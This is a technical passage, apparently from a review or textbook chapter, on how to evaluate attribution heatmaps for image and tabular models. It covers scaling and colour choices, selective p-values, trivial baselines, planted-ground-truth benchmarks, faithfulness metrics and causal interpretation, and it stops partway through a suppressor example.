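The number used to scale a heatmap should not depend on a single extreme pixel. Scaling (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 10) to its own range gives about (0, 0.01, 0.02, 1), which hides the differences between the first three cells. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* warns that such outliers can make a scaled map uninformative. Tětková and colleagues use the 99th percentile of all values in the set instead of the maximum.

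Weak maps may look blank on a shared scale. *Visualization for Multivariate Gaussian Anomaly Detection in Images* (2023) uses both separate and shared scales for heatmaps that split an anomaly score into components. Separate scales make each component's finer variations visible across images, while a shared scale shows which components contribute most.

Even a zero may come from the scaling. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) shows this for class activation mapping (CAM), the predecessor of Grad-CAM. Adding the same constant to the scores of all classes leaves every predicted probability unchanged, but it can change the CAM map. If the software replaces negative values with zero and divides by the maximum, the values (1, 2, 0, 3) become (0.33, 0.67, 0, 1). Adding 7 to each value first gives (0.8, 0.9, 0.7, 1), and subtracting 2 first gives (0, 0, 0, 1). Scaling the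 map so that its minimum becomes 0 and its maximum becomes 1 removes this dependence on the constant, but the coldest cell then always gets a zero, whatever it contributes.

### Signs, thresholds and colours

Many attribution methods give a colour pixel three numbers, for red, green and blue, and the software has to combine them. Tětková and colleagues compare the mean, the maximum, the largest absolute value and the root mean square. For a pixel with the values (3, −3, 0), these give 0, 3, 3 and 2.4. For a pixel with −3 in every channel, they give −3, −3, 3 and 3. The last two rules drop the sign, so strong evidence against a class gets the same colour as strong evidence for it.

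Heatmaps often discard the sign of the values. *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation* (2019) follows SmoothGrad's procedure of taking absolute values, adding up the three channels, capping the result at the 99th percentile and scaling it to between 0 and 1. This is reasonable for showing how strongly a pixel affects the score in either direction. If the direction matters, a scale with a neutral colour at zero is better. Tětková and colleagues use red for negative values, white for zero and green for positive ones.

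A threshold turns gradual differences into a region with a sharp border. If it keeps the hottest 20% of pixels, it will mark a fifth of the picture even when the map is pure noise. Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues (2026) measured how much a threshold can change the apparent quality of a map in *Explaining AI-Image Detection*, using heatmaps meant to locate AI edits in photographs. With the same detector, blanking pixels below the 80th percentile raised the share of heat inside the edited area from 27.8% to 47.6%, but lowered another measure of overlap, which uses the ranking of all the pixels, from 0.486 to 0.434.

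In *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, Zhao, Li and Berger (2023) found that the form of the display also significantly affected people's judgements of whether Grad-CAM maps matched an object in a photograph. They showed the maps as solid masks, contour lines or continuous heatmaps, and varied the range of values displayed. People were more willing to accept a map that extended past the edge of the object than one that covered too little of it, and they favoured maps whose values were nearly binary.

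On a light background, people tend to read darker colours as larger values, but *Effects of data distribution and granularity on color semantics* (2023) describes several exceptions. The background matters when the colours seem to vary in opacity, and associations such as light yellow with sunshine can override the usual reading. A colour bar with numbers prevents these misreadings and shows whether red means 1 or 0.51.

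### Why the hottest region looks exceptional

Even when the colour scale isn't misleading, the hottest region will look unusual because someone chose it for being hot. Suppose a brain scan differs from a reference scan only by random noise, and software divides both into 49 regions. Testing every region at the 5% level gives a 1 − 0.95⁴⁹, or about 92%, chance of at least one false alarm if the tests are independent. Someone who tests only the region with the largest difference will therefore nearly always find that difference "significant".

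A heatmap can cause the same selection bias less directly. A network that detects bright tumours may respond to a patch that noise happens to make bright, and a test of the patch's brightness then uses the same noise again. *Statistical Test for Saliency Maps of Graph Neural Networks via Selective Inference* (Nishino, Shiraishi and colleagues, 2025) calls this double-dipping. Researchers can often avoid it by choosing a hypothesis on one dataset and testing it on another. But a heatmap explains the output for one input, so there is usually no second dataset.

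Miwa, Duy and Takeuchi (2023), in *Valid P-Value for Deep Learning-Driven Salient Region*, correct for the selection instead. They treat each image as an unknown true signal plus normally distributed noise of known size. A CAM map of the image gives a hot region M, which contains every pixel above a fixed threshold. Their simpler test compares the average brightness in M with the average in the same place on a reference image from a healthy person:

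T = (average of the image over M) − (average of the reference over M)

The null hypothesis is that the true averages are equal. A naive p-value treats M as if someone had chosen it in advance. The selective p-value considers only the cases in which the network would have chosen the same region:

p = P(|T| ≥ |T observed|, given that the hot region is M)

As a simplified example, suppose T is standardised, so that under the null hypothesis it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the network marks this region only if T is above 2 or below −2. For an observed T of 2.2, the naive p-value is 0.0278. But under the null hypothesis T falls outside ±2 only 4.55% of the time, so the selective p-value is 0.0278/0.0455, or about 0.61, and 2.2 is an ordinary value given that the network marked the region. A T of 4 would still give a selective p-value of about 0.001, so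 the correction does not remove strong evidence.

In a real network, the values of T that lead to the same region are harder to find. Miwa and colleagues let one number vary and hold the rest of the information in the two images fixed. They then calculate the intervals of that number in which the hot region stays exactly the same. Their method requires a network built from piecewise linear operations, such as replacing negative sums with zero, so that a program can calculate where each interval ends.

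On artificial images of pure noise with 64 to 4,096 pixels, the selective test controlled false alarms at the 5% level, but the naive test did not. The Bonferroni correction also controlled false alarms but missed the most real signals. It is extremely strict because it divides the threshold by the number of possible regions, which is 2ⁿ for an image with n pixels.

CAM marked a region even on a brain image without a tumour. The naive p-value was 0.00, normally overwhelming evidence of a difference, but the selective p-value was 0.43. For an image with a tumour, both p-values were 0.00. In other examples without tumours, the selective p-values were 0.78 for the test of averages and 0.46 for a stricter null hypothesis that every pixel's true value matches the reference.

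The selective test shows whether the image content in the hot region differs from the reference, not whether the model used that content. The network affects the calculation only by determining which region to test. If a network recognised tumours by a mark in the corner of the scan but its heatmap happened to cover the tumour, the p-value could still be tiny. The test compares averages, so it would probably miss a texture that the network relied on if the texture's average brightness were normal. Healthy brains also differ from one another, so a real difference from the reference need not be a tumour.

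*Statistical Test for Attention Map in Vision Transformer* (Shiraishi, Miwa and colleagues, 2024) uses no reference image and instead compares the average brightness inside and outside the high-attention region. On a tumour-free brain image, the naive p-value was 0.000 and the selective one was 0.801. This also tests the image rather than the model, since even a region of plain black background would differ in brightness from the rest of the scan. A comparison with random networks checks whether a result depends on training.

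The contrast between hot and cold regions can carry information about where an abnormality is even when the diagnosis is wrong. Zain, Mahamud and colleagues (2026), in *Do deep chest X-ray classifiers explain where they look?*, used integrated gradients to explain three chest X-ray classifiers. When a classifier predicted the wrong finding, the heat was still concentrated on areas that radiologists had marked as abnormal, more than expected from a calculated chance level (p = 7.4 × 10⁻¹⁶).

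### Maps that never consult the model

A trivial control helps show whether a heatmap contains information about the model. Kuturin and colleagues used three such controls in a July 2026 study of AI-generated review photographs. Online marketplaces approve refunds partly based on review photographs, so a moderator who rejects one may need to justify the decision. The researchers used 169,751 genuine photographs and 16,776 generated ones to train detectors, holding out some of each for testing, and asked whether a heatmap could serve as evidence for the moderator's decision.

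They compared fifteen attribution methods with three controls: random noise, a blob in the centre of the picture and a drawing of its edges. They ran a deletion test on every map, replacing the deleted parts of the picture with blur, and measured the average fall in the detector's score. They then subtracted the result for the random map on the same picture. A map passed if the 95% interval for this difference lay entirely above zero.

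That made seventeen maps to compare with the random one, including the centre and edge controls. Twelve passed on 200 photographs with local AI edits, and eight of these also passed on 60 fully generated photographs. The table gives results for some of them. The region ensemble, one of the researchers' own methods, combines three maps and assigns heat to groups of similar neighbouring pixels. Overlap measures how well the map ranks edited pixels above unedited ones, with 1 as a perfect score. The last column shows how often the hottest point was inside the edit.

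| Map | Advantage, edited photographs | Advantage, generated photographs | Overlap with the edit | Hottest point inside the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random control | 0 | 0 | 0.170 | 7.5% |
| Centre control | +0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 | 56.0% |
| Edge control | +0.015 | −0.037 | 0.380 | 65.0% |
| RISE | +0.177 | +0.106 | too few maps | too few maps |
| Occlusion | +0.176 | +0.113 | 0.256 | 60.5% |
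| Attention rollout | +0.159 | +0.078 | 0.360 | 42.0% |
| Region ensemble | +0.155 | +0.059 | 0.466 | 44.0% |
| SmoothGrad | +0.128 | +0.069 | 0.197 | 30.0% |
| Integrated gradients | +0.119 | +0.069 | 0.180 | 17.0% |
| LayerCAM | +0.025 | +0.015 | 0.164 | 8.0% |
| Grad-CAM for transformers | +0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 | 9.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | −0.002 | −0.016 | 0.183 | 20.5% |

The six methods from RISE to integrated gradients passed on both kinds of photograph, while the centre and edge controls and all three versions of Grad-CAM passed on neither. On generated photographs, the centre control was worse than random, with an interval from −0.120 to −0.002. If no map had a real advantage, we would expect fewer than one of the 34 intervals to lie above zero by chance, so the twenty passes cannot be due to luck.

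A heatmap can satisfy the rule without showing how the detector told generated photographs from genuine ones. Attention rollout came third on both kinds of photograph, although it never uses the detector's score. The detector was a small classifier on top of a ready-made image network, which the researchers left unchanged. Rollout uses only the image network, so its map would be the same if the classifier had learned a different task. The map can still mark places that matter to the detector. Kuturin and colleagues call their rule necessary but not sufficient, and say that they have not demonstrated a faithful explanation.

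The result also depended on the detector. An earlier detector classified 96 of 100 edited photographs as real, so its scores held little evidence of editing for any map to locate. On those 100 photographs, no map did measurably better than the random one. RISE produced maps without any positive heat for exactly the 96 photographs that the detector missed.

The earlier maps may still have carried information. The estimate for attention rollout was +0.24, with an interval from −0.04 to +0.56. With the later detector, which recognised 75 of the 200 edits, the interval was about an eighth as wide. Doubling the number of photographs would normally narrow an interval by a factor of about 1.4, so most of the improvement must have had another cause. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) also found that rankings of attribution methods do not carry over between convolutional networks and vision transformers.

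The centre and edge controls looked much better when Kuturin and colleagues measured where the heat was instead of how it affected the score. The edge drawing had its hottest point inside the edit more often than any method that gave a usable map for all 200 photographs. The centre blob nearly equalled the best overlap, 0.462 against 0.466. Edits in this collection were often near the middle of the picture, and a large edit almost has to include the middle. The region ensemble had better overlap than the blob on 58 photographs with small edits (0.336 against 0.290), but worse overlap on the eight with the largest edits (0.743 against 0.925).

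A localisation score therefore means little unless it is compared with the score of a central blob on the same pictures. The marked areas are also imperfect targets, because they show where the researchers asked an editing tool to make changes. For one tool, a median of 34.5% of the changed area was outside the requested region. One of the researchers' own methods overlapped with the edits less than random noise did (0.138), but it passed the deletion test on both kinds of photograph.

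The choice of replacement also complicates the deletion test. On the earlier detector, Kuturin and colleagues repeated the test with the average colour instead of blur. The estimated advantage of the map made by blurring groups of similar pixels changed from −0.755 to +2.359, and that of the region ensemble changed from −0.835 to +1.798. All of the intervals included zero, so neither version of the test separated these maps from random noise. The centre blob also changed sign, from −0.761 to +1.412, although it is the same blob in every picture. These swings are a reason to distrust that comparison, but they don't favour the average colour over blur. They did not repeat this check on the later detector, so all twelve passes depend on blur, which occlusion also uses to make its maps.

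### When retraining changes the ranking

Sometimes the contrast between two regions depends on the random seed used in training. Suppose cell 5 of an image is always a copy of cell 1. A model with the term 3x₁ and a model with the term 3x₅ then make the same predictions, and training could produce either one. But accurate heatmaps of the two models highlight different cells.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) proved in *The Attribution Impossibility* that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be at once faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and complete, meaning that it always ranks one feature above the other. If one model relies more on feature A and an equally good model relies more on feature B, any fixed order of A and B is wrong for one of them. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

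Averaging the attributions of many models makes the ranking more stable. Let Δ be the average gap between two features' attributions, and σ the standard deviation of that gap from one training run to the next. Caraker and colleagues give the number of models needed as

M = 2.71 × σ²/Δ², rounded up

If σ is twice Δ, then M is 11. If the gap is normally distributed, a single model would rank the two features in the wrong order about 31% of the time, and the average of 11 models about 5% of the time. For true duplicates, Δ is zero and no number of models gives a reliable order. The average then approaches a tie, which describes the data correctly but does not accurately describe any one model. A hospital that runs the model with 3x₁ still needs a map with the heat on cell 1.

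The theorem concerns the overall importance of features, so it applies to pixels in a single image's heatmap only by extension. But neighbouring pixels are often nearly identical, and the same reasoning suggests that small differences in heat between them mean little. Their total heat is a safer guide, just as cells 1 and 5 in the example together contribute the same amount in both models. However, larger regions do not necessarily give a more faithful map. In the review-photograph study, blurring groups of similar pixels gave a better overlap with the edits than blurring square patches (0.424 against 0.256), but a smaller advantage in the deletion test (0.135 against 0.176).

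*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simple index of stability, 1/(1 + D), where D is the average distance between an explanation and the explanations produced after small changes. The changes can be noise in the input, a redundant feature, a retrained model or a slight shift in the data. An index of 1 means the explanation does not change. With ordinary distances, the index also depends on the scale of the heat values. If D is 1, the index is 0.5, but dividing every heat value by 100 raises it to 0.99. Maps therefore need a common scale before their stability can be compared.

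A high index is not evidence of faithfulness, and Sengupta and colleagues present it as a complement to faithfulness tests. Kuturin and colleagues added slight noise to photographs and found that, in the worst case, the pixel rankings of three gradient-based methods became almost unrelated to the original ones. The controls did not change at all. Stability under noise does not establish faithfulness either, because a fixed blob in the middle of the picture would be perfectly stable.

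### Why this class and not that one

A heatmap can be stable and faithful to one class score without showing why the model scored that class above another. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) distinguish the question "why husky?" from "why husky and not shih-tzu?". Evidence that the animal is a dog helps answer the first question, but not the second if it supports both breeds equally.

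Suppose the four-cell model f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂ + 5x₃ + min(x₄, 1) is the score for husky, and the score for shih-tzu is g(x) = 3x₁ + 2x₃. For the image (1, 2, 0, 3), husky wins by 6 to 3. Occlusion with black gives these maps:

| Question | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Why husky? | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Why shih-tzu? | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Why husky and not shih-tzu? | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

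Cell 1 is the hottest in the husky map, but it has no effect on the choice between the breeds. Blacking it out lowers the husky score from 6 to 3 and the shih-tzu score from 3 to 0, so the gap between them remains 3. Blacking out cell 2 lowers the husky score only to 4, but reduces the gap to 1. An ordinary deletion test measures only the husky score, so it would give a better result to a map that ranks cell 1 first.

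The third row is the first two rows' difference, which is valid only if both maps use the same method, baseline and scale. If the shih-tzu score contained x₁ instead of 3x₁, cell 1 would favour husky by two points. But if each map were scaled to a maximum of 1 before subtracting, the difference in cell 1 would still be zero.

Elisha and colleagues propose a deletion test for such comparisons. For a map of "why husky and not shih-tzu", the test blacks out the hottest 10% of the image, then 20%, and so on up to 90%. At each step, it subtracts the probability of husky from that of shih-tzu, and it then computes the area under the resulting curve. A larger area counts as better, because removing what distinguishes a husky should raise the probability of shih-tzu relative to that of husky.

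This test can also give a map a good score for the wrong reason. If the original probabilities are 0.8 for husky and 0.1 for shih-tzu, the difference is −0.7. Once enough of the picture is black, the network may give both breeds a probability near zero, which raises the difference to about 0 even though the network no longer detects either dog. Elisha and colleagues report that blur, noise and other replacements gave consistent trends, but it is still worth checking whether the shih-tzu's own probability rose.

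## What happens when the right answer is planted in advance?

It is hard to choose between tests that alter an image because nobody knows the correct heatmap for a real photograph. Researchers can instead build a known answer, called planted ground truth, into artificial data or an artificial model and score heatmaps by how closely they match it. The four-cell model f is a small example because its formula shows everything it does.

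Even f had several correct maps, however, because the methods measured different things. Anyone who plants an answer therefore also has to decide what its numbers mean, such as the effect of a small change or the contribution compared with black. How researchers plant the answer also determines what it is true of:

| How researchers plant the answer | What the answer is true of |
|---|---|
| They generate artificial images and labels by a rule | The data, and the trained network only if it learned the rule |
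| They insert a cue into real images | The data, and the trained network if it can't succeed without the cue |
| They remove parts of artificial images and record the effect on a trained network | The trained network |
| They set a network's weights by hand and design data to match | Both |

### A climate with a known formula

Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2022), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature. Each had 458 cells, which recorded how far the water was above or below its usual temperature. The output stood for the climate of some region, and it was a sum with one term per cell:

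F(x) = C₁(x₁) + C₂(x₂) + … + C₄₅₈(x₄₅₈)

A function of this form is called additively separable. Each Cᵢ was a zigzag of straight segments passing through zero, so a cell at its usual temperature added nothing. Since no term combines two cells, cell i contributes exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ) compared with a baseline of zero, and these contributions form the planted map.

A network trained on 900,000 of the maps explained just over 99% of the variation in the output for the other 100,000. Mamalakis and colleagues then measured the correlation between each heatmap and the planted map. The correlation averaged almost 0 for the gradient and SmoothGrad, but about 0.8 for gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

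The gradient is calculated correctly, but it scores low because it shows the effect of slightly warmer water, while the planted map records each cell's contribution at the actual temperature. If a cell's term is 2x and the water is one unit colder than usual, the cell contributes −2, but its gradient is +2. Cold water is as common as warm water in these data, so the gradient has the opposite sign from the contribution about half the time.

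The scores of 0.8 fall short of 1 because of the network, not the methods. For F, occlusion with 0 and integrated gradients from a baseline of zero both give exactly Cᵢ(xᵢ), so both would have scored 1 if the network had computed F perfectly. The network predicted the output almost perfectly but didn't divide it among the cells as F does. This is probably because neighbouring patches of ocean warm and cool together, so a network can shift weight from one to another with little effect on its predictions.

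A linear regression on the same data is a clearer example. It explained only 65% of the variation, and its gradient-times-input maps had an average correlation of about 0.55 with the planted map. Gradient times input is exact for a linear model, so these heatmaps were faithful to the regression. They scored poorly on the benchmark because the regression approximated F poorly.

### Circles and squares

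In *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) had a convolutional network decide whether circular or square frames covered more area in pictures of 65 × 65 pixels. After training on 450,000 pictures, the network was right slightly more than 99% of the time. The planted map for "circles" marks every pixel in a circular frame as evidence for that answer, every pixel in a square frame as evidence against it, and the background as irrelevant.

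The table compares the two benchmarks. The figures for circles and squares come from a few sample pictures, but the same methods ranked highest and lowest on a larger set.

| Method | Correlation, sea temperatures | Correlation, circles and squares |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient; SmoothGrad | about 0 | not comparable |
| Gradient times input; integrated gradients; basic LRP | about 0.8 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
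| Occlusion | about 0.8 | not tested |
| Deep SHAP, which approximates Shapley values layer by layer | not tested | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| LRP with positive contributions only | 0.58 in one example, ignoring signs | 0.1 to 0.2 |
| LRP with different rules for different layers | not tested | 0.8 to 0.9 |

The version of LRP that keeps only positive contributions failed because it passes the sign of the output back to every pixel. As a result, it coloured both circles and squares as evidence for the winning class, which no plausible way of solving the task would justify.

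The mixed LRP rule's lead is harder to interpret. The planted map has the same value throughout a frame, which favors smooth maps over speckled ones. But a network could rely on some of a frame's pixels more than others to measure its area, and a faithful map would then be uneven.

Mamalakis and colleagues also subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the network's first layer so that no prediction changed. The frames now had the value 0 and the background −1. Gradient times input, integrated gradients and most versions of LRP stopped colouring the insides of the frames because these methods assign no relevance to an input of zero. Moving the baseline for integrated gradients from 0 to −1 as well would restore its original map exactly.

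### When an edge filter wins

Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, hid T-shaped and L-shaped blocks in noisy 64 × 64-pixel pictures. In the simplest task, the label depended on which shape was present. In another, the shapes' positions and rotations varied between pictures. In a third, every picture contained both shapes, each brighter or darker than the background, and the label depended on whether their brightness matched, so neither shape alone gave any information about the label. They tested sixteen attribution methods on three kinds of model, along with four trivial controls: two edge filters, random noise and the picture itself.

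One of their measures was the share of a map's heat that fell on the planted shapes. On smooth, cloudy backgrounds, an edge filter beat nearly all the attribution methods in the moving-shape and matching-shape tasks. The backgrounds were much blurrier than the shapes, so the shapes probably supplied most of the sharp edges. Clark and colleagues advise caution about the moving shapes, which had to be unusually conspicuous for the models to reach 80% accuracy. Still, an attribution method that scores below an edge filter has not been shown to add anything. Kuturin and colleagues want every evaluation to compare methods with the best trivial control, not just with a random map.

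For the planted answer in *XAI-TRIS*, Clark and colleagues call a pixel important only if it is statistically associated with the label, so heat on a suppressor counts as an error even when the model uses it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) uses the same pictures, and brain scans with artificial lesions, to test a method designed to avoid such heat.

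A model may also use only some of the planted pixels, and Clark and colleagues accept that a map of those pixels would be equally correct. Measuring the share of heat that falls on the shapes allows for this, because the heat doesn't have to cover them completely. But models that solved the same task produced very different maps, with false heat in different parts of the background. The benchmark can't show whether the methods were inconsistent or the models used different pixels.

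### Making sure that the network uses the cue

The main objection to planting the right answer in the data is that a network may solve the task without using it. In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a network on pictures with informative objects in the centre and at the edge. The network reached 100% accuracy on its training pictures using only the objects at the edge. A faithful heatmap of this network would not highlight the centre, and would score lower as a result, because the planted answer includes the objects there.

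Putting the cue into real photographs doesn't remove the problem. One earlier dataset always showed dogs against one kind of background and birds against another, and its makers expected a correct map to highlight only the background. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* that a network trained on this dataset could also classify the animals accurately with no background.

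It can be safer to test only which of two heatmaps should be hotter at a given place, because that doesn't require knowing exactly how hot either should be. Yang (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, pasted objects into photographs of scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object should be hotter in the first network's map than in the second's.

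Zhou and colleagues went further and removed the alternatives. They took photographs of pairs of similar bird species and assigned the labels at random, so the birds no longer predicted anything. They then altered every image with a positive label, for instance by adding a watermark or blurring a region. If each original label survives with probability r and flips otherwise, a network that ignores the alteration can expect an accuracy of at most

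max(r, 1 − r)

With random labels, r is 0.5 and the limit is 50%. Seventy of the 100 networks were more than 95% accurate, so they must have used the alteration.

Nearly all the heat for these networks should therefore lie in the altered region. None of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. A version of Shapley values did best, with an average of 69% of its heat in regions that covered 40% of the image, compared with 40% for a map with no information.

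Zhou and colleagues also count heat as correct in any region where an alteration could have occurred, because a network may use the absence of a cue. For example, if positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have one at the bottom, a network may use only the top edge. Heat at the top of a negative image is then correct, although nothing was added there. This rule can still miss faithful heat outside those regions, because a network may detect an unusually bright region by comparing it with its surroundings.

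### Building the network by hand

Zhang and colleagues answered the objection more completely by choosing the network's weights themselves. Their main network finds the most common colour among the patches in a picture. For whole-number brightness values, they built a unit I_N(x) that outputs 1 if x equals N and 0 otherwise. A detector for a colour with red, green and blue values R, G and B is then

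C = max(0, I_R(r) + I_G(g) + I_B(b) − 2)

A pixel that matches all three values gives 3 − 2 = 1, and one that matches only two gives 0. The rest of the network adds up the matches for each colour. It has 17 layers and 675,033 parameters. Every pixel in the coloured patches matters equally.

The attribution methods still disagreed. Deep SHAP found the patches but gave some pixels positive values and others negative values, even when the pixels were neighbours with similar colours. A failure like this disproves the claim that a method works for every network of this kind, though Zhang and colleagues point out that passing the test would not prove it.

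Hand-built networks can have unusual gradients, though. Between whole numbers, I_N forms a tent that peaks at the target colour N, so the output rises just below N and falls just above it. Every matching pixel sits exactly on the peak, where the slope is undefined and the gradient depends on a software convention. A trained network probably wouldn't have this problem at every important pixel.

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) makes it possible to check how far such results transfer. Its tests are modelled on unit tests in software engineering, which are small programs that each check one behaviour. Each test on tabular data pairs artificial data with a hand-built network, and Lee, Wong and colleagues repeated these tests on ordinary trained networks. The table shows average errors, so lower is better. Kernel SHAP estimates Shapley values by fitting a linear model.

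| Behaviour tested | Method | Hand-built network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One input cancels another | Integrated gradients | 0.175 | 0.060 |
| One input cancels another | Shapley values, by sampling | 0.055 | 0.068 |
| One input changes another's weight | Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.084 |
| One input changes another's weight | Shapley values, by sampling | 0.073 | 0.074 |
| Logical OR | Gradient times input | 3.287 | 0.066 |
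| Logical OR | Kernel SHAP | 0.352 | 0.180 |

Rankings of attribution methods on hand-built networks transfer badly to trained networks. On hand-built networks, Shapley values do better than integrated gradients when inputs cancel and worse when they interact. On trained networks, both gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. For logical OR, the order of the two methods reverses. Lee and colleagues suspect that the hand-built network makes cancellation unusually hard for gradients because it sets the gradient in the hidden layers to zero, while a trained network spreads the same behaviour over many units.

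The trained networks aren't a clean test either, because part of the gap between a heatmap and the planted answer may again come from the network's own errors. The image tests have the same ambiguity. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, integrated gradients put 95% of its heat on the shape for a convolutional network but only 68% for a vision transformer, which may actually have used more of the background.

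Hand-built networks are more convincing as a way to find faults in software. DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP, should give no credit to inputs that can't affect the output. In one test, a widely used program for DeepLIFT produced an average error of 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to a normalisation step applied in the wrong place. The error fell to 0 when they ran DeepLIFT on the scores before they were converted to probabilities and applied the step there.

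### Measuring the answer from a trained network

*FunnyBirds* (2023) avoids guessing what a network has learned. It contains 50,500 computer-drawn images of 50 invented bird species, which differ in their beaks, wings, feet, eyes and tails. To find the importance of a part, the software draws the same bird without it and records the change in a trained network's output:

gⱼ = f(x) − f(x without part j)

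The training images include birds with missing parts, so the altered bird resembles images the network was trained on. This removes the main weakness of deletion tests on photographs. The answer accurately describes how the network behaves, even if the network makes mistakes.

The benchmark still answers only one particular question. As with occlusion, the beak and the tail both get zero if either one alone is enough to identify the species. Shapley values would divide the credit between them, and the benchmark would count this as an error.

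Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, extended the approach to bird silhouettes, time series and tables of numbers. For tables, they lowered one input by a hundredth of its range and recorded the change in the output. On an overlap score with a maximum of 1, the gradient scored 0.980 and integrated gradients 0.642. The effect of such a small step is almost the definition of a gradient, so the choice of test largely determined the winner. In the sea-temperature benchmark, which planted each cell's whole contribution, the gradient scored about 0.

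On the silhouettes, the ranking of methods also depended on the metric. LIME had the lowest overlap of the six methods tested (0.293, against 0.380 for the best) but the highest score for separating important from unimportant pixels (0.932, where chance is 0.5). The software had divided each picture into segments before running LIME, which kept the heat off the background but did not put it on the right parts of the bird.

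Benchmarks that differ in these ways often rank different methods first. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, asked a network questions about scenes of simple objects, so that each question determined which objects mattered. Some of their conclusions about ten methods contradicted earlier comparisons. Miró-Nicolau, Moyà-Alcover and Arias-Duart (2026), in *Exploring SAIG Methods for an Objective Evaluation of XAI*, reviewed sixteen image benchmarks with planted answers. Together, these had tested 32 methods, and they did not agree on the best one. Some methods never came first, which is weak evidence against them. In twelve of the sixteen, the planted answer was only a mask of important and unimportant pixels, so it couldn't show whether a region twice as hot mattered twice as much.

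### Testing the faithfulness tests

Planted answers can also help researchers choose a faithfulness test for heatmaps of real photographs, where no answer is available. Domeniconi and colleagues placed circles, squares and triangles on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. They used the same backgrounds for every shape, so the background could not predict the label. Four networks classified about 99% of new pictures correctly. The researchers then computed heatmaps with ten attribution methods, measured how closely each map matched the shape's outline, and checked which faithfulness tests gave the best scores to the closest matches.

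The widely used Average Drop test did worst. It multiplies the picture by the heatmap, which darkens the cold areas, and measures how far the class probability falls. A map that is hot everywhere leaves the picture unchanged and gets a perfect score. On real photographs, a map with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels scored about as well as genuine heatmaps.

The best test on the artificial pictures was ARCC, which Domeniconi and colleagues designed themselves. It combines three numbers between 0 and 1. R is the result of ROAD, which replaces pixels with a blend of their neighbours. H measures how similar the map remains when the software recomputes it on the darkened picture, and K is the average heat over the whole picture:

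ARCC = 3 / (1/R + 1/H + 1/(1 − K))

Two high terms can't make up for one very low term in ARCC. If the three terms are 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, their ordinary average is 0.63, but ARCC is only 0.25.

In the same check on *FunnyBirds*, ARCC and ROAD did not clearly differ, and Average Drop was again the worst. ARCC's lead on the first dataset may partly reflect the small shapes there, since its 1 − K term gives higher scores to maps with little heat. The *FunnyBirds* result may favour ROAD, because the scores in *FunnyBirds* and ROAD both depend partly on what happens when something is removed from the picture.

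Average Drop's failure is easier to generalize to real photographs because its cause doesn't depend on the artificial pictures. ARCC and ROAD also gave low scores to meaningless maps of 1,000 ImageNet photographs. That is a useful minimum, but rejecting a uniform grey map is much easier than identifying the more faithful of two reasonable heatmaps.

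## Can a heatmap support a causal story?

A benchmark with a planted answer can show that a heatmap describes a model correctly, but people often want to use the map to decide what to do. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application, and an attribution map highlights salary most strongly. A higher salary figure might get the application approved. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, point out that people typically assume such a change would also make the applicant more likely to repay, but the map is no evidence for that separate claim.

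### Changing the input and changing the world

Editing the salary figure intervenes on the model's input without changing the applicant's actual salary. Actually giving the applicant a raise may also change other things, including other inputs to the model.

Changing an input in the data file and changing it in the world can have different effects, even in a very simple model. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, the target is y, the input x₂ is unrelated to y, and the other input is x₁ = y − x₂. The model x₁ + x₂ recovers y exactly. If y stays at 1 and x₂ is 2, then x₁ is −1 and the output is 1. Changing only x₂ to 3 in the data file raises the output to 2. But if x₂ rises to 3 in the world, x₁ falls to −2 and the output is still 1.

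An attribution map can at best show how changes to the input affect the model's output. The gradient shows the effect of a tiny change to a single pixel, and occlusion shows the effect of replacing a region with content the user chose. A readout map of attention weights or probe outputs involves no intervention, so to find out what the internal state does, researchers must change it and run the rest of the network. A prediction map shows the model's predictions under conditions like those in its data. A high predicted number of burglaries in a district is not an estimate of how many an extra patrol would prevent.

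Predicting the effect of an intervention in the world requires an experiment or knowledge of what causes what. Haufe and colleagues mention a genetic condition that affects behaviour. A model may detect the condition from the behaviour, so editing the behaviour in the patient's record will change the diagnosis, even though treating the behaviour will not change the patient's genes.

### A useful input that is unrelated to the target

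A heatmap can also highlight an input that isn't even correlated with the target. A suppressor is an input that is unrelated to the target but helps the model cancel noise in another input. Suppose y is 1 for patients with a disease and −1 for an equal number without it, and a model receives two measurements:

x₁ = y + η₁ and x₂ = η₂

The noise terms η₁ and η₂ are normally distributed with variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8. Since x₂ contains only noise, a diagnosis based on it alone would be a coin toss. But x₂ also reveals much of the noise in x₁. The best estimate of η₁ is x₂ multiplied by

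0.8 × √0.8 / √0.5 ≈ 1.01

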